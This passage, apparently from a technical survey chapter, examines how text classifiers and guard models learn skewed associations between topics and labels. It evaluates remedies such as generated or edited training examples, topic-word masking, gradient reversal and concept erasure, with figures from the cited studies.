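
Bias@C can detect a problem that accuracy misses. A classifier of film reviews had a Bias@C of 12.1 for the concept "music", although its accuracy was 88.9% on reviews that mentioned music and 91.6% on the others. Higher accuracy on positive reviews about music offset much of the loss on negative ones.

Zhou and colleagues then deliberately made the skew worse. For each of twelve concepts in four collections of reviews, they deleted every review that mentioned the concept and had the less common sentiment, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, on the rest. Average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% on reviews that mentioned the concept, and from 78.1% to 76.6% on other reviews. Restaurant reviews that mentioned food were among the worst affected, with Bias@C rising from −0.7 to 14.9 and accuracy falling from 74.1% to 58.1%. Some of the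 damage may come from having less data, since the deleted reviews weren't replaced. Bias@C also didn't rise for every concept. It fell to 8.3 for music, even though no negative review left in the training data mentioned it.

They tested three remedies on the eight concepts with a Bias@C above 1 after ordinary training. The figures below are averages over those concepts, ignoring the sign of Bias@C:

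| Training data | Bias@C | Accuracy, concept mentioned | Accuracy, concept not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 79.2% | 78.9% |
| Downsampled | 3.43 | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Generated reviews added | 2.74 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| Concept words masked | 4.41 | 79.6% | 79.1% |

Adding generated reviews reduced the bias most and gave the best accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept. Masking did little. Downsampling did reasonably well on average, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept for four of the eight concepts. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

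Each remedy also failed in some cases. For colour in shoe reviews, Bias@C rose from 1.4 to 2.1 with generated reviews, 2.5 with downsampling and 5.9 with masking. For shoe style, adding generated reviews lowered it only from 11.6 to 9.2. On yes-or-no questions about history passages, downsampling turned a bias of 5.2 towards "yes" into one of 9.0 towards "no". With Llama 2, a larger language model, generated reviews raised the bias for music from 5.4 to 8.0, while masking lowered it to 2.7. Across the ten review concepts tested on Llama 2, masking did about as well on average (3.0) as generation (2.9), so the clear advantage of generation may be specific to the smaller model.

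The way ChatGPT produced the reviews probably limits what a classifier can learn from them. ChatGPT received a review that had the right sentiment but didn't mention the concept, and had to add a mention of it. To a complaint about a zoo's unclear signs, for example, it added a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices. A classifier can learn from this that negative reviews sometimes mention food, but much less about how people complain about food. Similarly, inserting a mention of last night's football match into a polite gardening post would even out the base rate but wouldn't teach the classifier that "shoot" is harmless in a match report.

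### Matched prompts for guard models

A guard model needs harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, builds them into the training data. The company wrote a policy with 2,940 subcategories, and language models generated about 1.26 million training and test prompts from it. Every harmful subcategory has a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. For example, the subcategory on using accelerants for arson lists "pour pattern" and "ignition point" as terms shared with fire investigation and fire science courses.

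The benign prompts take one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, law, journalism or forensics, and refer to real cases, laws or agencies. Each pair goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier is never tested on the benign twin of a harmful prompt it was trained on. Of the prompts, 35% are harmful, 48% are benign but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are everyday requests.

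The smaller of the two resulting models, with 0.8 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones over seven public benchmarks. Its average F1 was 90.9, versus 87.0 for the best competing open model. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, the report gives conflicting error rates: 4.7% and 7.7% in one table, and 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

The company also reviewed 1,420 of its models' apparent errors and judged the benchmark label wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels lowers the smaller model's share of missed harmful prompts to 3.1%. That figure is too favourable, since the company judged the labels by its own policy and reviewed only apparent errors, so any model output that matched a wrong label still counts as a success. The review is more convincing about false positives, because the company accepted 97% of those as real mistakes.

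No experiment in the report isolates the effect of the pairs. That would require a second model trained on the same amount of data, but without the benign counterparts or with unrelated benign prompts instead. The competing models differ from HaloGuard in size, base model, policy and training data. HaloGuard's prompts also imitate the style of prompts in the training sets of several benchmarks, which may account for some of its lead.

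Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *BingoGuard*. They had GPT-4o pick out the words that made harmful prompts harmful, such as "kill", and then write harmless prompts containing those words. One example they gave it was a question about how to keep rain from "ruining" a picnic. This method breaks the link between a word and the label, but not the link between a topic and the label. A guard model trained on a prompt about a programmer "killing" a process may still flag every question about weapons, since none of the new prompts has to be about weapons. They also told GPT-4o to make the prompts as harmless as possible and to avoid ambiguity, so few of the prompts are likely to be hard cases. They varied the base model, the training rounds and the use of severity ratings, but they didn't test a version without these prompts.

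### When the classifier can recognize the new texts

Texts written by a language model may differ from texts written by people in ways that a classifier can detect. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) cites several studies that found linguistic differences between the two. If only one label has generated texts, a classifier can predict that label from the generator's style.

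Suppose that, in the football example, the developer adds 800 generated acceptable posts, so that football posts are evenly split between abusive and acceptable, but the classifier can tell generated posts from human-written ones. Of the human-written football posts, 900 are still abusive and 100 acceptable. The classifier can then reduce its loss most by labelling football posts in the generator's style as acceptable and still adding 2.2 to the log-odds of abuse for all other football posts. It would therefore treat real posts exactly as it did before the developer balanced the labels.

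The developer has to balance the labels within each source as well as within each topic. Generating equal numbers of abusive and acceptable posts wouldn't do this, because the human posts would still be 90% abusive. The developer can reweight the human posts separately, or have the same language model rewrite all the football posts, including the abusive ones, so that style no longer predicts the label.

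The same reasoning applies to texts that people wrote for another purpose. If Dixon and colleagues' network had recognized encyclopaedia prose perfectly, about 58% of the remaining texts with "gay" would still have been toxic, and false positives would hardly have fallen. But they did fall for sentences that look nothing like encyclopaedia prose, so the network evidently applied at least part of what it had learned from articles to other kinds of text. Perhaps it would have applied more if the added passages had been comments.

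The clearest case of a giveaway comes from HaloGuard, whose early training data included translations of the harmful prompts but not of the benign ones. The model learned to treat text in a non-Latin script as unsafe, and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The company then translated both members of each pair. That helped, but the smaller model still wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to the low share of harmful prompts in those languages, about 29% and 30%. That explanation doesn't fit the paper's own figures, because the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25%), where the model wrongly flagged only 22.5% of safe prompts. Having both labels in every language wasn't enough to prevent these errors, and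 the paper doesn't establish why.

Outside text classification, Compton, Zhang and Puli (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a new data source does harm. They trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using four datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a model trained on data from just one. Images from each hospital have recognizable features, and if a disease is more common in one hospital's images, the model can learn to predict the disease from those features. Balancing the combined data only sometimes solved the problem.

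Before relying on new texts, a developer can test for a giveaway by training a separate classifier to tell them from the old ones, using only texts with the same topic and label. If this classifier does little better than chance, there is probably no obvious giveaway. If it succeeds easily, the main classifier could learn the same distinction. Removing near-duplicates, as Lago and colleagues did with generated texts, also helps because a language model may produce the same harmless post many times with slight changes. The test set should contain only real texts from actual use, whatever goes into the training set.

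### When edited pairs teach only the edit

Researchers can also create training posts, called counterfactually augmented data, by making small edits that reverse the label of existing posts, as in contrast sets. This avoids most differences of source, because the topic and most of the wording appear once with each label.

Wang and Culotta, whose classifiers did so much worse on edited reviews than on the originals, tried adding edits to the training data as well. They compared human and automatic edits of 1,707 film reviews:

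| Added to the training reviews | Accuracy, original reviews | Accuracy, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Automatic edits, words chosen by program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Automatic edits, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Human edits | 81.8% | 86.9% |

The automatic edits replaced words such as "boring" with their opposites and reversed the label. Human edits improved accuracy on edited reviews by 25 points without lowering accuracy on the originals. Automatic edits with well-chosen words improved accuracy on edited reviews by nearly as much, but lowered it by 4 points on the originals. The trade-off was much worse on book reviews, where automatic edits raised accuracy on edited reviews from 51.4% to 72.0% but lowered it on the originals from 88.8% to 75.2%.

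These gains may overstate what the classifier learned, because people edited the test reviews in much the same way as the training reviews. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the benefit extends to other kinds of edit. They used sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI. If the first sentence says that two children are eating pizza, an editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the training edits change only verbs, the same numbers appear with both labels, so the model can learn to ignore numbers, just as it learns to ignore the topic.

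They proved a version of this for a linear model. Suppose the real evidence and the misleading feature are equally strong, and the edits change only some of the real evidence. If the changed part accounts for less than about 77% of the real evidence's strength (measured as a squared distance between the labels), the model is further from the ideal one than a model trained without the edits.

The experiments partly bear this out. Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs, either all unedited or half of them edited in one particular way:

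| Training pairs | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Words inserted | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Words replaced | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Training on each kind of edit helped on tests of the same kind and hurt on the others, though results varied by up to 5 points between runs. Replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, did better than no edits on tests of inserted and replaced words but worse on tests of negation. Edits were more useful for yes-or-no questions about passages, where replacing single words improved accuracy on all five kinds of test, including by nearly 10 points on changed numbers. The edits made up only about 7% of that training set, so the model still had many unedited examples to learn other evidence from.

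Editors' habits can also create new giveaways. Joshi and He found that human-edited sentence pairs strengthened the existing link between negation words and contradiction. Similarly, if editors always made football posts acceptable by deleting a slur, the classifier would learn that football posts without slurs are fine and would miss the sarcastic ones.

More varied edits reduce the problem. Joshi and He kept the size of the training set fixed and got higher accuracy on MultiNLI as they included more kinds of edit. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) retrieves naturally occurring text and gives it to a language model as a basis for its edits. This made the edits more diverse and improved accuracy on unfamiliar data more than other ways of adding data did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) argues that minimal edits are often unrealistic and too uniform, and also reports gains on unfamiliar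 sentiment data from freer rewrites. However, freer rewrites match the original texts less closely, so a developer who uses them has to check that the topic stays the same.

### Choosing what to collect

The developer can use learning curves to see which group would benefit most from new texts. For each group, they train the classifier with a quarter, a half and then all of that group's examples, keeping the other groups' examples unchanged. They test each version on the same held-out texts.

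A simple learning curve can be misleading here. The ideal classifier from the football example already knows how to weigh the evidence, so new posts can't teach it anything. Its errors on acceptable posts fall anyway as the base rate in the training data changes:

| Acceptable football posts, alongside 900 abusive ones | Acceptable posts flagged | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 1.8% |
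| 200 | 40% | 4.0% |
| 400 | 28% | 8.0% |
| 900 | 16% | 16% |

The developer could get the result in the last row by weighting the original 100 posts, without adding any. The developer should therefore give the two labels equal total weight at every point on the curve, so that any remaining improvement comes from what the classifier learns from the additional posts.

Suppose that with equal weights, the classifier wrongly flags 30% of acceptable football posts after training on 25 of them, 26% after 50 and 23% after 100. The second doubling lowers the error rate by three quarters as much as the first. If this pattern continues, the error rate would fall to about 21% with 200 posts and about 18% with 800. On a site with 10,000 acceptable football posts a day, going from 23% to 18% would prevent 500 wrongful flags a day. The developer can make the same estimate for gardening and start by collecting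 texts on the topic where they would prevent the most harm for the money.

Some texts within a group are more useful to label than others. In active learning, the developer uses the current classifier to choose which texts to label next, usually those with the least certain predictions. If 90% of the platform's football posts really are abusive, only one in ten random football posts is acceptable. Among those that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.5, about half are acceptable. Labelling these posts therefore yields acceptable examples five times as fast as random sampling, and the examples are ones that are hard to classify. But this method tends to miss acceptable posts that the classifier scores as clearly abusive, so some of the labelling budget should go to random posts from the topic.

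Yin and colleagues used their guard model's mistakes to choose harmful responses for its training data. They trained a first version, ran it on a pool of generated responses, and replaced training examples with responses that it had apparently misclassified as safe. Some of those responses really were safe, so they kept a replacement only if at least one of two other guard models flagged it as harmful. One round of this raised average F1 on public tests from 82.1 to 84.1 and the share of harmful responses detected in their own test from 75.9% to 79.2%, with no increase in the number of training examples. With a smaller base model, the gains were only about 1 point. The results support choosing examples this way, although the experiment concerned severity of harm, not skewed topics.

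It is best to fix the stopping rule before collection starts, since it is tempting to try one more batch. A reasonable rule is to stop when the group's error rate reaches the target, or when two successive doublings of the added examples each lower it by less than a point. With 400 test posts and an error rate near 20%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the developer should compare successive classifiers on the same posts and examine the ones they label differently. The developer should also track errors in the topic's other group, in case fewer false positives come with more missed abuse. The final error rate should be measured on posts that were not used to decide when to stop.

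A plateau in accuracy shows only that more texts of the same kind won't help. Wang and Culotta saw accuracy level off after people had chosen about 100 words for the automatic edits, probably because the remaining words were rare and tended to occur in reviews the program could already edit. A developer whose error rate levels off above the target should try a different source or kind of text before giving up on new data.

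### What the new examples cost

The cheapest source depends largely on why the topic was skewed. If a keyword search caused the skew and only 5% of football posts on the platform are abusive, nearly every random football post is one of the missing examples. If the skew is real, acceptable posts are hard to find. The estimates below are for 800 acceptable football posts, assuming that a person needs 15 seconds to read and label a post and, as Gardner and colleagues found for most datasets, one to three minutes to edit one:

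| Method | Human work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Label random posts, if 5% are abusive | 842 posts | 3.5 hours |
| Label random posts, if 90% are abusive | 8,000 posts | 33 hours |
| Label posts scored near 0.5, if 90% are abusive | 1,600 posts | 7 hours |
| Edit abusive posts by hand | 800 edits | 13 to 40 hours |
| Generate posts and check them all | 800 posts | 3 hours |
| Take passages from sports articles and check a quarter | 200 passages | 1 hour |

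Generating the missing examples costs almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues spent about $300 on ChatGPT for their whole project, including labelling concepts in five datasets. At the same prices, 800 posts would cost about $2 if each needed a prompt of 1,500 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). The main expense is checking that the posts have the right label and sound like a football fan wrote them.

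Researchers disagree about the cost of human editing. Joshi and He cite one study that found edited examples worthwhile only when they were much cheaper than new ones, and another that found that both cost about the same per example. Editing therefore makes the most sense for test sets, which need only a few hundred close pairs, or when real exceptions are too rare to find.

A language model could also label the random posts, which would remove most of the human work from the first three rows. However, *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels did worse than those trained on human labels. Discarding uncertain labels and combining several answers recovered only 60% to 75% of the difference. If the language model also labels football posts partly by their topic, it would put the original skew back into the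 new data.

Abusive gardening posts are harder to get by any method. Encyclopaedias don't contain them, random samples of posts rarely include them, and language models often refuse to write them. When HaloGuard's developers had prompts translated, they typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful ones in each language to refusals. A 20% loss turns an evenly split set into one that is 44% harmful. A developer who generates both labels should therefore count how many examples of each the model returned, because refusals can recreate the gap that the new examples were meant to fill.

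## Can a classifier be made to ignore the topic?

A developer who can't get enough acceptable football posts could try to keep the classifier from using the topic. A classifier that can't distinguish football posts from gardening posts can't add 2.2 to the log-odds of abuse because a post is about football. The developer can delete the words that indicate the topic, or train the network so that its internal features no longer indicate it. Both methods have improved classifiers on some datasets and made them much worse on others.

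### Deleting the topic's words

The simplest method is to list the words most typical of each topic and blank them out in the training data and in incoming texts. Wegge and Klinger did this with the ten most typical words of every topic in their emotion datasets. For theft, the ten were "theft", "stealing", "stole", "thief", "robbery", "thieves", "stolen", "borrowed", "robbers" and "cash". Eight of these are forms of "thief", "steal" and "rob", so a text about a burglar and a missing wallet would still be recognizably about theft. Removing only three or five words per topic made little difference to the classifier's scores.

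Blanking out more words hides more of the topic but also removes useful evidence. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to guess the native language of people writing in English on Reddit. It learned to rely on place names, such as "Helsinki" for Finnish speakers. It was right 52.5% of the time on the Europe-related forums it had trained on, but only 25.7% on unrelated forums. When they blanked out the 20 words most closely tied to each language and retrained the classifier, accuracy on the unrelated forums fell to 21.9%. With 200 words per language, it was 20.8%. Even with 50 words blanked out, the classifier still gave a lot of attention to "eu" and "uk".

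Deleting mentions of gender has a similar weakness. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) warns that models trained on text with no explicit mention of gender can still reproduce a gender bias in the labels. Masking also had little effect in Zhou and colleagues' tests on reviews.

### Training against a topic predictor

Gradient reversal changes the network's features, not the text. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues developed it in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) for classifiers that train on one kind of text, such as film reviews, and are then used on another, such as book reviews. When the method is applied to topics, the network has three parts: shared layers that turn each text into features, a label predictor that uses those features, and a topic predictor that uses the same ones.

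The topic predictor learns to minimize its own loss, L_topic. The shared layers and the label predictor learn to minimize

L_label − λ·L_topic

Subtracting L_topic trains the shared layers to produce features from which the topic predictor can't identify the topic. In practice, the developer puts a gradient reversal layer between the shared layers and the topic predictor. This layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so training adjusts the shared layers to make the topic harder to predict. After training, the developer discards the topic predictor, so incoming texts don't need topic labels.

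The strength λ is hard to set. The table compares three sets of features for the invented posts, using the log losses of ideal predictors. Training favors the set with the lowest value in the column for the chosen λ.

| What the features keep | L_label | L_topic | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and other evidence | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Other evidence only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.64 |
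| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.69 |

Of these three, the network does best to keep the topic at λ = 0.1 and to drop only the topic at λ = 1, which is what the developer wants. At λ = 2 it does best to throw everything away and guess. (A real network can also settle on something in between.)

Making a classifier ignore the topic can also remove evidence of abuse, because that evidence helps predict the topic. Most abusive posts in the dataset are about football, so a topic predictor that guesses "football" whenever evidence other than the topic points to abuse is right about 77% of the time. Reducing its accuracy to 50% requires destroying the evidence of abuse.

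### Six collections of emotional texts

Wegge and Klinger tested word removal and gradient reversal on six collections: three of personal reports about emotional events, and one each of tweets, sentences from fairy tales and Reddit posts. The collections were labelled for emotions, for appraisals (how the writer judged an event, for example whether they felt in control of it) or, in two cases, for both. A topic model found 8 to 13 topics in each collection. A few of these, such as "fear" and "shame", were nearly the same as labels, much like the "cursing" topic that Davidson and Bhattacharya found.

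For each topic in turn, they trained RoBERTa on texts about the other topics. They then tested it on new texts about those topics and on the topic it had never seen. These are the F1 scores on unseen topics:

| Collection | Labels | Ordinary training | Words removed | Gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR (reports) | Emotions | 59 | 59 | 65 |
| ENISEAR (reports) | Emotions | 69 | 54 | 68 |
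| enVENT (reports) | Emotions | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| TALES (fairy tales) | Emotions | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| SSEC (tweets) | Emotions | 46 | 37 | 23 |
| *Average* | *Emotions* | *62* | *57* | *58* |
| ENISEAR (reports) | Appraisals | 70 | 56 | 54 |
| enVENT (reports) | Appraisals | 63 | 61 | 44 |
| APPReddit (Reddit) | Appraisals | 66 | 56 | 56 |
| *Average* | *Appraisals* | *66* | *57* | *51* |

The abstract's statement that gradient reversal mitigates topic bias fairly describes the results on ISEAR and, to a lesser extent, on the emotion labels in enVENT, but average scores for both emotions and appraisals fell. They also fell on the topics seen in training, from 66 to 62 for emotions and from 69 to 52 for appraisals.

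Wegge and Klinger also judge the methods by the gap between scores on seen and unseen topics. On ISEAR, gradient reversal narrowed this gap from 9 points to 6. The average gap for emotions stayed at 4, however, and the one for appraisals narrowed from 3 to 1 only because scores fell more on seen topics than on unseen ones. A small gap does not show that a classifier is accurate, since one that guessed at random would have no gap.

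Even the gain on ISEAR is a little doubtful. Much of it seems to come from the classifiers trained without the topic "death". With ordinary training, those classifiers did much worse on every topic, including the ones they had trained on. An unstable training run might explain that more easily than topic bias alone.

Wegge and Klinger attribute the collapse on SSEC to the classifier having relied so heavily on topic that it couldn't find enough other evidence. But the ordinary classifier scored 47 on seen topics and 46 on unseen ones, which doesn't look like heavy reliance on topic. Gradient reversal lowered scores by 10 to 23 points on the four tasks where a text can have several labels (SSEC and the three appraisal tasks), while scores on the other four changed by between −2 and +6 points. Wegge and Klinger used λ = 0.1 throughout because larger values hurt performance, but perhaps even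 that was too strong for tasks with several labels.

Word removal did the most harm on ENISEAR, which has only 1,001 short reports. Blanking out 130 different words there lowered the score for emotions on unseen topics from 69 to 54.

This test also differs from the football problem because a classifier that has never seen a football post can't have learned to treat football as a sign of abuse. A closer test would measure accuracy on the exceptions within a familiar topic, such as funeral stories that express pride.

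### Why the topic survives and the evidence doesn't

*Topics to Avoid* also tested gradient reversal, on essays by English learners from eleven native-language groups. Accuracy was 12.7%, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues had more success with a method that alternates between training the topic predictor and training the rest of the network to make that predictor fail. This also failed at first, because the network still encoded the topics, but in a new form that the topic predictor learned to detect in the next round.

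Their solution was to train a new topic predictor in every round, keep the old ones, and train the network against one of them, picked at random, at each step. On essay questions that the classifier had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.4%, with almost no loss on familiar ones. On Reddit, the new classifier depended less on place names but was less accurate than the ordinary one on both the familiar forums (48.8% against 52.5%) and the unrelated ones (22.9% against 25.7%).

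Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain why removing whatever a topic predictor uses also removes some of the evidence about the label. A topic predictor trained on skewed data learns to use that evidence because it helps to predict the topic. They prove that this can happen even when the topic's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

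Null-space projection fits a linear classifier for the unwanted concept, deletes the direction it uses from the features, and repeats. One study applied it to classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so the right outcome was no change. On MultiNLI, whenever negation was correlated with the label, removing it eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. Stopping early did not avoid the problem. In an artificial task where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop only after several rounds, and by then changing the concept shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points. The procedure had made the classifier depend on the concept it was supposed to remove. Adversarial training did the same to another classifier that had not used the concept.

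Kumar, Tan and Sharma recommend routinely applying the method to a classifier known not to use the concept, to see whether anything changes. A developer could get such a classifier by training on football posts alone.

### Erasing the topic from a finished representation

Recent work has mostly tried to remove a concept from a pretrained language model's representations without retraining the whole network. This can work well when the concept is largely separate from the content. Fan, Tian and colleagues (*The Medium Is Not the Message*, 2025) removed information about a document's source or language. Results on document similarity and clustering improved for every model and task they tried, and performance on unrelated benchmarks did not suffer.

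Linear erasure multiplies each representation x by a matrix P, chosen so that the result has zero covariance with the concept z:

P·Cov(x, z) = 0

After that, no linear classifier can predict the concept. But this can overcorrect when topic and label are correlated. In the invented set, the average evidence score is +0.8 for football posts and −0.8 for gardening posts, because most football posts are abusive and most gardening posts aren't. The matrix hides the topic by making the two averages equal, which amounts to subtracting 0.8 from every football score and adding 0.8 to every gardening score. A classifier fitted to the adjusted scores is too lenient on football posts, missing 42% of the abusive ones, and too strict on gardening posts, wrongly flagging 42% of the acceptable ones.

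Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, 2025) add a second condition, P·Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y), which preserves the covariance between the representation x and the label y. They tested the method by removing language information from representations of toxic comments in three languages, and gender information from representations of professors' biographies. Its lead over two earlier methods, in both average and worst-group accuracy, grew as the concept became more correlated with the label in the training data. However, they prove that the second condition makes no difference if the developer refits the last layer without regularization, because all methods that delete the same directions then give identical predictions.

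Nonlinear methods also guard against classifiers that combine features in more complicated ways. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the concept. Because the second network receives the concept separately, the compressed version doesn't have to contain it, and a penalty discourages the first network from including it. On BERT's representations of the occupation biographies, a classifier could then guess gender correctly only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, while another still got 74% of the professions right. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method got 56% or 61% of the professions right, depending on the version, so a good deal of the accuracy lost with earlier methods was avoidable.

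Simai and colleagues themselves point out that no method can remove all of a concept and keep all the useful content if that content also reveals the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) found in controlled tests that existing methods either left much of the concept in place or lost everything useful. Other researchers try to limit the side effects. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, let the developer choose how many dimensions to delete. Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, allow only changes that keep a representation similar to those of natural texts.

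Chew and colleagues suggest preserving the meaning of topic words instead of hiding it. To keep training from moving words like "people" closer to insults, they penalized changes to each word's pretrained representation. After training, the toxicity of the words closest to "people" had changed no more than in a model trained on unbiased data. The method doesn't require a topic predictor or a list of suspect words.

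### When ignoring the topic is the wrong aim

Better methods can't remove the conflict between hiding a topic and predicting a label that is correlated with it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier flags the same share of posts on two topics, its error rates on them must satisfy

error(football) + error(gardening) ≥ |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8

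A classifier that flags half the posts on each topic must miss abuse in at least 40% of football posts, because 90% are abusive, and wrongly flag at least 40% of gardening posts, because only 10% are. At these base rates, even a classifier with perfect evidence would have an average error rate of 40% if its flags had to give no information about the topic. The invented classifier with an evidence threshold of 0 has an error rate of only 16%. It gives no weight to the topic, but still flags 77% of football posts and 23% of gardening posts because it finds more abuse in football posts.

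Equal error rates are therefore a more sensible aim than equal shares of flagged posts. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier can have equal error rates even when the base rates differ. With gradient reversal, a developer can pursue this aim by training the topic predictor on posts weighted so that all four groups count equally. Evidence of abuse then no longer helps the predictor guess the topic, so training no longer pushes the network to remove that evidence. But the developer could also train the label predictor on the same weighted posts, which removes the skew without a topic predictor.

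The topic can also be legitimate evidence, such as when its base rate in use matches the training data. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, give the example of a film review that includes the rating "8/10". The rating misleads a classifier if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but helps if the rest is ambiguous. They propose estimating how much a feature really affects the label and training the classifier to give it that much influence.

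They define the effect as the average change in the label when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same:

τ = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)]

Here X is the rest of the text, and g is the true probability of the label with the feature present (1) or absent (0). The obvious way to estimate the effect is to train an ordinary model, switch the feature on and off in each text, and average the change in its predictions. But that model may already have learned an exaggerated effect. Bansal and Sharma add a correction based on the model's errors, with more weight on texts where the feature is unexpected. A comment containing "kill" got a weight of about 6 if the rest of it made the word unlikely, and less than 2 if the rest was violent too. In one test with an artificial feature whose true effect was 50 percentage points, the ordinary estimate was off by 17 points and the corrected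 one by 1.5.

The classifier then minimizes its usual loss plus a penalty:

loss + λ·[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ]²

where f is the classifier's own prediction. Setting τ to zero trains it to ignore the feature. For their experiments they used an equivalent that is easier to train, adding copies of the texts with the feature switched and the labels chosen to match τ. They tested it on toxic comments, using a sample in which "kill" was strongly linked to toxicity, and on film reviews with ratings:

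| Method | Comments: overall accuracy | Comments: group average | Reviews: overall accuracy | Reviews: group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4% | 65.2% | 89.0% | 56.3% |
| Feature deleted | 78.4% | 66.0% | 78.7% | 76.8% |
| Null-space projection | 78.6% | 64.8% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Downsampling | 77.3% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 74.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.2% | 67.1% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
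| Effect set to zero | 78.9% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 68.0% |
| Effect matched to estimate | 79.7% | 66.3% | 89.4% | 63.4% |

The group average weights the four combinations of feature and label equally. Matching the estimated effect gave the best overall accuracy on both datasets and also raised the group average, avoiding the usual trade-off. But the gains on the comments were about a point or less. The classifier was right on only 10% of the harmless comments containing "kill", up from 6% with ordinary training, while downsampling reached 28% and group DRO 45%. On the reviews, setting the effect to zero gave a better group average than matching the estimate, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. In the same table, deleting the rating, downsampling and group DRO all had higher group averages on the reviews than Bansal and Sharma's two versions, although Bansal and Sharma say theirs were the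 highest.

The estimate also assumes that any text has some chance of occurring both with and without the feature, and that the rest of the text captures whatever else links the feature to the label. The developer must also be able to switch the feature without spoiling the text. This is feasible for a single word or a rating, the only features Bansal and Sharma tried, but a developer cannot remove a topic, such as football from a match report, without changing the rest of the text.

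Biased labels also distort the estimate. In the toxicity data, the estimated effect was about zero for "guys" but 22 percentage points for "gay". Bansal and Sharma take this as a possible sign of bias among the labellers. A developer who agreed would set the effect of "gay" to zero.

The method's most serious problem for a topic with skewed labels is that it can't correct for how the posts were collected. Suppose a search for abuse produced the whole skew in the invented set, and football has no effect on whether a post is abusive. Among training posts with equally strong evidence, football posts would be abusive far more often than gardening posts. Even a perfect estimate from this data would be that football raises the probability of abuse by about 47 percentage points, and the method would train the classifier to preserve that effect. The developer would have to estimate the effect from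 a random sample of the platform's posts.

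## Do language-model moderators and AI misuse filters have the same fault?

The classifiers discussed so far learned from labelled examples of their task, so a developer can count the labels in each topic. Many moderation systems now skip that training and use a general-purpose language model to classify posts as toxic or not. Such a model may still associate some topics with harm because of the text it learned from or its later safety training, but there are no task labels to count, so researchers have to infer the association from the model's answers. Outsiders who study an AI company's misuse filters face much the same problem, since they usually see only which requests the filters block.

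### Asking a language model whether a comment is toxic

A common explanation for false positives is that language models react to swear words and slurs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, using about 78,000 comments that people had judged harmless. They used one model to mark the comments that contained an offensive term, then asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. GPT-4o classified 50% of the comments with an offensive term as toxic, compared with 6.6% of the rest. Comments without such a term still made up 42% of the false positives, because there were over five times as many of them.

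By Wang and colleagues' own counts, the share of false positives that contain no offensive terms depends on how they put the question, although they describe it as roughly half regardless. With GPT-4o rating toxicity from 1 to 5, the share was 54% when the threshold for flagging a comment was 3, but only 24% when it was 4. Either way, offensive words don't account for all the errors.

To find out whether topics account for some of the rest, they took short comments without offensive terms and asked the same model who would be likely to write each one, and in what situation. They then used a text-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, to measure how close the comment and the imagined scenario each were to a topic such as politics. Their topic amplification index is

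I(t) = share of scenarios closer to topic t than their comment − share further from it

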